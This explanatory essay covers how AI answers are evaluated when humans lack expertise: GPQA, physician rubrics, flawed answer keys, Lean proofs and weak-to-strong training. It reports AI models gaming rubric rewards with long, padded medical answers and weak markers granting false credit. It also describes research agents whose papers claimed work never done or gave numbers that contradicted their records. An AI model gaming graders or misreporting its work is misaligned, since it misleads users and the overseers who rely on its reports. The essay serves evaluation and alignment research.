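In 2023 David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They meant the questions to be "Google-proof", so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts scored 65% on questions in their own field and skilled non-experts scored 34%. The non-experts could use the whole web and spent over 30 minutes on each question on average.

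Each question has four options. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the experts knew about 53% of the answers, and the non-experts found about 12% of them with half an hour of searching.

The size of this gap depends on which questions the researchers kept. The best-known part of GPQA, the 198 "Diamond" questions, includes only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, according to insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Some of those non-experts were probably unlucky, and a new group would do a little better. Most AI-written text also involves easier questions than these. In Recchia and colleagues' study, two people with a web search and no AI scored about 90% on questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Still, GPQA is one of the clearest measurements of a knowledge gap, because it shows that non-experts cannot answer some scientific questions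 even with time and sources.

Current models outscore both the experts and the non-experts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the Diamond questions. Vals AI no longer tests new models on these questions because the scores no longer distinguish one model from another (*GPQA Diamond*). The human scores of 65% and 34% come from the full question set, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a person checking a model this accurate could raise its score by at most 3.7 percentage points, and wrongly rejecting a few right answers would cancel that gain.

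### The price of an expert

Developers have a practical reason to look for experts. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models often already judge text better than non-expert raters, so only the best human ratings can improve them further. He adds that people who can judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire.

Researchers can find experts through a company that recruits by subject. Surge AI found experts in mathematics and in each of 30 college subjects for *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), at $250 an hour. Xu and colleagues' experts took 15 to 30 minutes to compare two long answers. At $250 an hour, each comparison would cost $62.50 to $125, and 100,000 comparisons would cost roughly $6 million to $12.5 million.

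Researchers had models answer exam questions that came with images, and picked responses that reached the correct final answer. Experts then read the reasoning, and the researchers discarded 40% of the samples because the reasoning was flawed. A program that compared only the final answers would have passed all of these samples. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may reason better.

A physicist is an expert in only part of physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, including one on black strings and another on the flow of a fluid over a flat plate. A typical problem would take a leading expert on its topic about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set.

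Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* when they matched physics problems with reviewers from the right subfield. Their large team of professors and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale, could review only 56 of the 70 problems in one collection because they lacked people and expertise for the rest.

### Writing the knowledge down

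An expert can help evaluate more answers by writing a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and letting others do the marking. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and an AI model usually applies them.

Suppose a patient on warfarin asks what to do about a new prescription for fluconazole. A pharmacist might write this rubric.

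| The answer... | Points |
|---|---|
| says that she may need less warfarin and should call her doctor | 5 |
| lists signs of bleeding | 2 |
| names other drugs that interact with warfarin | 2 |
| suggests carrying a list of her medicines | 1 |

A layperson can apply the first line without knowing what CYP2C9 does, because the pharmacist has already supplied that knowledge. The usual score is

(points for the criteria that the answer meets) / (total points available).

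An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 5/10. An answer that recommends the patient take more warfarin but meets the other three criteria also scores 5/10. The pharmacist could subtract points for that mistake, but only if she anticipated it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when training rewards rubric scores. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the detailed physician-written rubric for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer got the main decision right for the patient.

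| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on added-up points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on summed points answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

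The researchers attribute the drop in appropriateness to scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and found that naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Their remedy groups related criteria and awards points only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Most of the loss remained, so adding up points is probably not the whole explanation. An AI judge, rather than physicians, produced all of these scores.

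Applying an expert's rubric still takes some understanding of the subject. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with one AI as the marker, and compared its marks with those of three stronger AIs. When the marker was weak, it increasingly gave credit that all three rejected. In medicine, the share of newly earned credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. For example, the marker accepted half of a two-part requirement, or mistook a mention of the right topic for the right claim.

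A stronger marker made far fewer of these mistakes, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubric did not cover. AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original and found that factual correctness had fallen. The trained model had learned to include more of what the rubrics rewarded. Longer answers with more claims leave more room for false ones, and no rubric writer can list every false statement an answer might contain.

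Rubrics can also be too strict. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) applied its rubrics for physics research to the reference papers and reports on which the tasks were based. Many got full marks, but one original paper scored 50%, and two other references failed a requirement the rubric marked as essential. A published paper may leave out something the task asks for, in which case a marker who follows the rubric would penalise good work.

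Having a model write the rubric saves the expert's time but reintroduces the knowledge gap. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes cases in which poor answers get full marks under rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question.

### When the answer key is wrong

These methods use expert judgement as the standard. But experts miss errors and disagree with one another, as earlier comparisons showed, and results from strong models now show how often the experts' answer keys are wrong.

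FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and other experts reviewed. When Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, about eight times the rate that the second human review had found.

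Ansari and colleagues found a similar pattern in physics. For three collections that draw on existing exercises and exams, their experts examined 152 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have failed every attempt. They attributed only four of these failures to the model. In the rest, the question was flawed, the answer key was wrong, or the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One problem asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the answer key gave √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave the model no credit.

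The 152 cases are not a random sample, because the experts looked only at answers marked wrong. They would have missed wrong answers that matched an incorrect answer key. In another collection, CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

In Chandra and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra correctly solved some problems that specialists had gotten wrong, even though the problems came from the specialists' own research. Astra could search the literature and run programs, and it solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. Its average cost was $2.33 per problem, while an expert at $250 an hour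 would cost $2,000 for a problem that took an eight-hour day.

Training a model on the original answer key would have penalised those correct answers. In this case the specialists could follow the calculation and find their own mistakes, so they improved the key. Agreement between a specialist and Astra is harder to interpret, because a mistake they shared would not have shown up, and some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems.

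### Work without an answer key

It is harder to judge whether a piece of research answers its question than to check the answer to a physics calculation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' own authors reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

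The agent did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. On one question, it tested a handful of signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A reader without his background could have followed every experiment without noticing how weakly they supported the conclusion.

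AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections before the authors saw the papers. But the reviewers listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. As evaluators, the authors contributed more by weighing the flaws and knowing which were fatal than by finding them.

The study covers only two papers because each review took an expert days. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but both models are several months old.

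*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested more papers by having scientists at American national laboratories write down the conditions that a follow-up to their own research must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Even an expert could miss these problems when reading only the paper, while someone with the records could find them with much less expertise, so this part of the problem is a lack of access to the records.

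### Proofs that a computer checks

Proof assistants such as Lean can check a mathematical argument without relying on anyone's judgement of its steps. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. Lean would reject the three-line argument that 3 divides n until someone supplied the missing fact about prime numbers. Once Lean accepts a proof, an evaluator can be confident that the formal statement is true without understanding why.

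Lean can therefore check answers that no expert knows. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3%).

When a proof checker such as Lean verifies a proof, a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. One of the student arguments in Selden and Selden's study proved that if n is a multiple of 3, so is n², when the task was to prove the converse. If someone had entered the statement the student proved into Lean instead of the converse, Lean would have accepted the proof, because the statement is true and the reasoning is sound.

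The same mistake is harder to see in advanced mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof, with a formal version, that settled the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a solution can break down in a finite time, or "blow up". The problem requires the fluid to start with a smooth motion and finite energy. Suppose that a formal statement left out the condition about energy. This flow, in a fluid of density 1, would then be enough to prove it:

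velocity = (x/(1 − t), −y/(1 − t), 0), pressure = −x²/(1 − t)².

The flow satisfies the equations exactly, is smooth at the start, and becomes infinite at time t = 1. But its speed increases without limit with distance from the centre, so its energy is infinite from the start. Lean would accept a proof that used this flow, and only someone who knew why the energy condition mattered would see that the proof solved an easier problem. Checking the statement and its definitions is much less work than checking a long proof, but it still requires an expert.

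Formal checking could also expose the error about the screening test. If someone wrote the two kinds of accuracy as P(positive | ill) = 0.99 and P(negative | healthy) = 0.99, Lean would not accept the conclusion that P(ill | positive) = 0.99, because it doesn't follow without a base rate. An evaluator who had never heard of base rates would learn that something was missing. However, a translator with the same misconception might write "99% accurate" as P(ill | positive) = 0.99, and Lean would accept the proof in one step. Formal checking also doesn't test whether the premises are true. If one of them wrongly stated that CYP2C9 activates warfarin, Lean would accept the conclusion that the patient needs more of the drug.

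A correct proof may also be of little help to its readers. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes an exercise in which mathematicians graded AI-written proofs. Some of the correct proofs were quite different from the human ones, and others were strange or clunky. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems. They objected to treating solutions as the goal, because solutions are only a proxy for understanding. Training that rewards a model only for proofs that Lean accepts does not favour proofs that people can learn from.

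Most arguments outside mathematics have no formal version, and programs that judge ordinary reasoning can rely on the same kind of shortcut as people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examined programs meant to detect faulty reasoning by AI models. The researchers replaced each final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. A program that judged the reasoning should have told sound reasoning from unsound about as well as before, but the performance of several programs changed substantially because they had taken much of their evidence from the final answer.

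### Learning more than the labels contain

If neither an expert nor a program can check the answers, a developer might still train a good model on imperfect ratings. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model stood in for the human evaluators. The researchers trained it on gold labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the result with the same strong model trained on gold labels, and calculated

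share of the gap recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on gold labels − weak model).

If a weak model scores 60% on a task, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a model of about GPT-2's ability, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to keep its own answer where it was confident. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about these tasks, and the weak labels mainly indicated which task to do. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does, ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

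AI agents have since begun to improve such methods. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment in which several agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels, and outperformed people who had worked on the problem for a limited time. The agents could tell which ideas worked because the researchers had gold labels to score them against, but no such labels exist for questions that no expert can answer.

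Shared errors are the hard case because a model can learn them as a rule. Suppose evaluators label 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and 100 of these depend on base rates. On the other 900, the evaluators are right 90% of the time and their errors are random. On the 100, a shared misconception makes them wrong 90% of the time. A model that judged every answer correctly would match 810 + 10 = 820 of the labels. A model with the same misconception but no other errors would match 810 + 90 = 900. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the misconception. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate this problem, because a future model trained on a vast amount of human writing may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model.

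One response is to do without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model label a set of examples itself. Their method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be labelled correct. The researchers then trained the model on these labels. On tests of mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness, this worked about as well as training on gold labels and better than training on labels from crowd workers. The truthfulness test consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, so the model evidently contained some correct information that its human raters lacked.

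The method can bring out only what the model already represents clearly. It did no better than guessing when the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference they had invented, for poems that mention the sun. Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. If a model had learned the common mistake about screening tests, it could consistently label every paragraph that makes the mistake as correct. Its labels would conflict only if the examples also included a count of the people who test positive, and the model labeled as correct the statement that 99 of those 1,098 people are ill.
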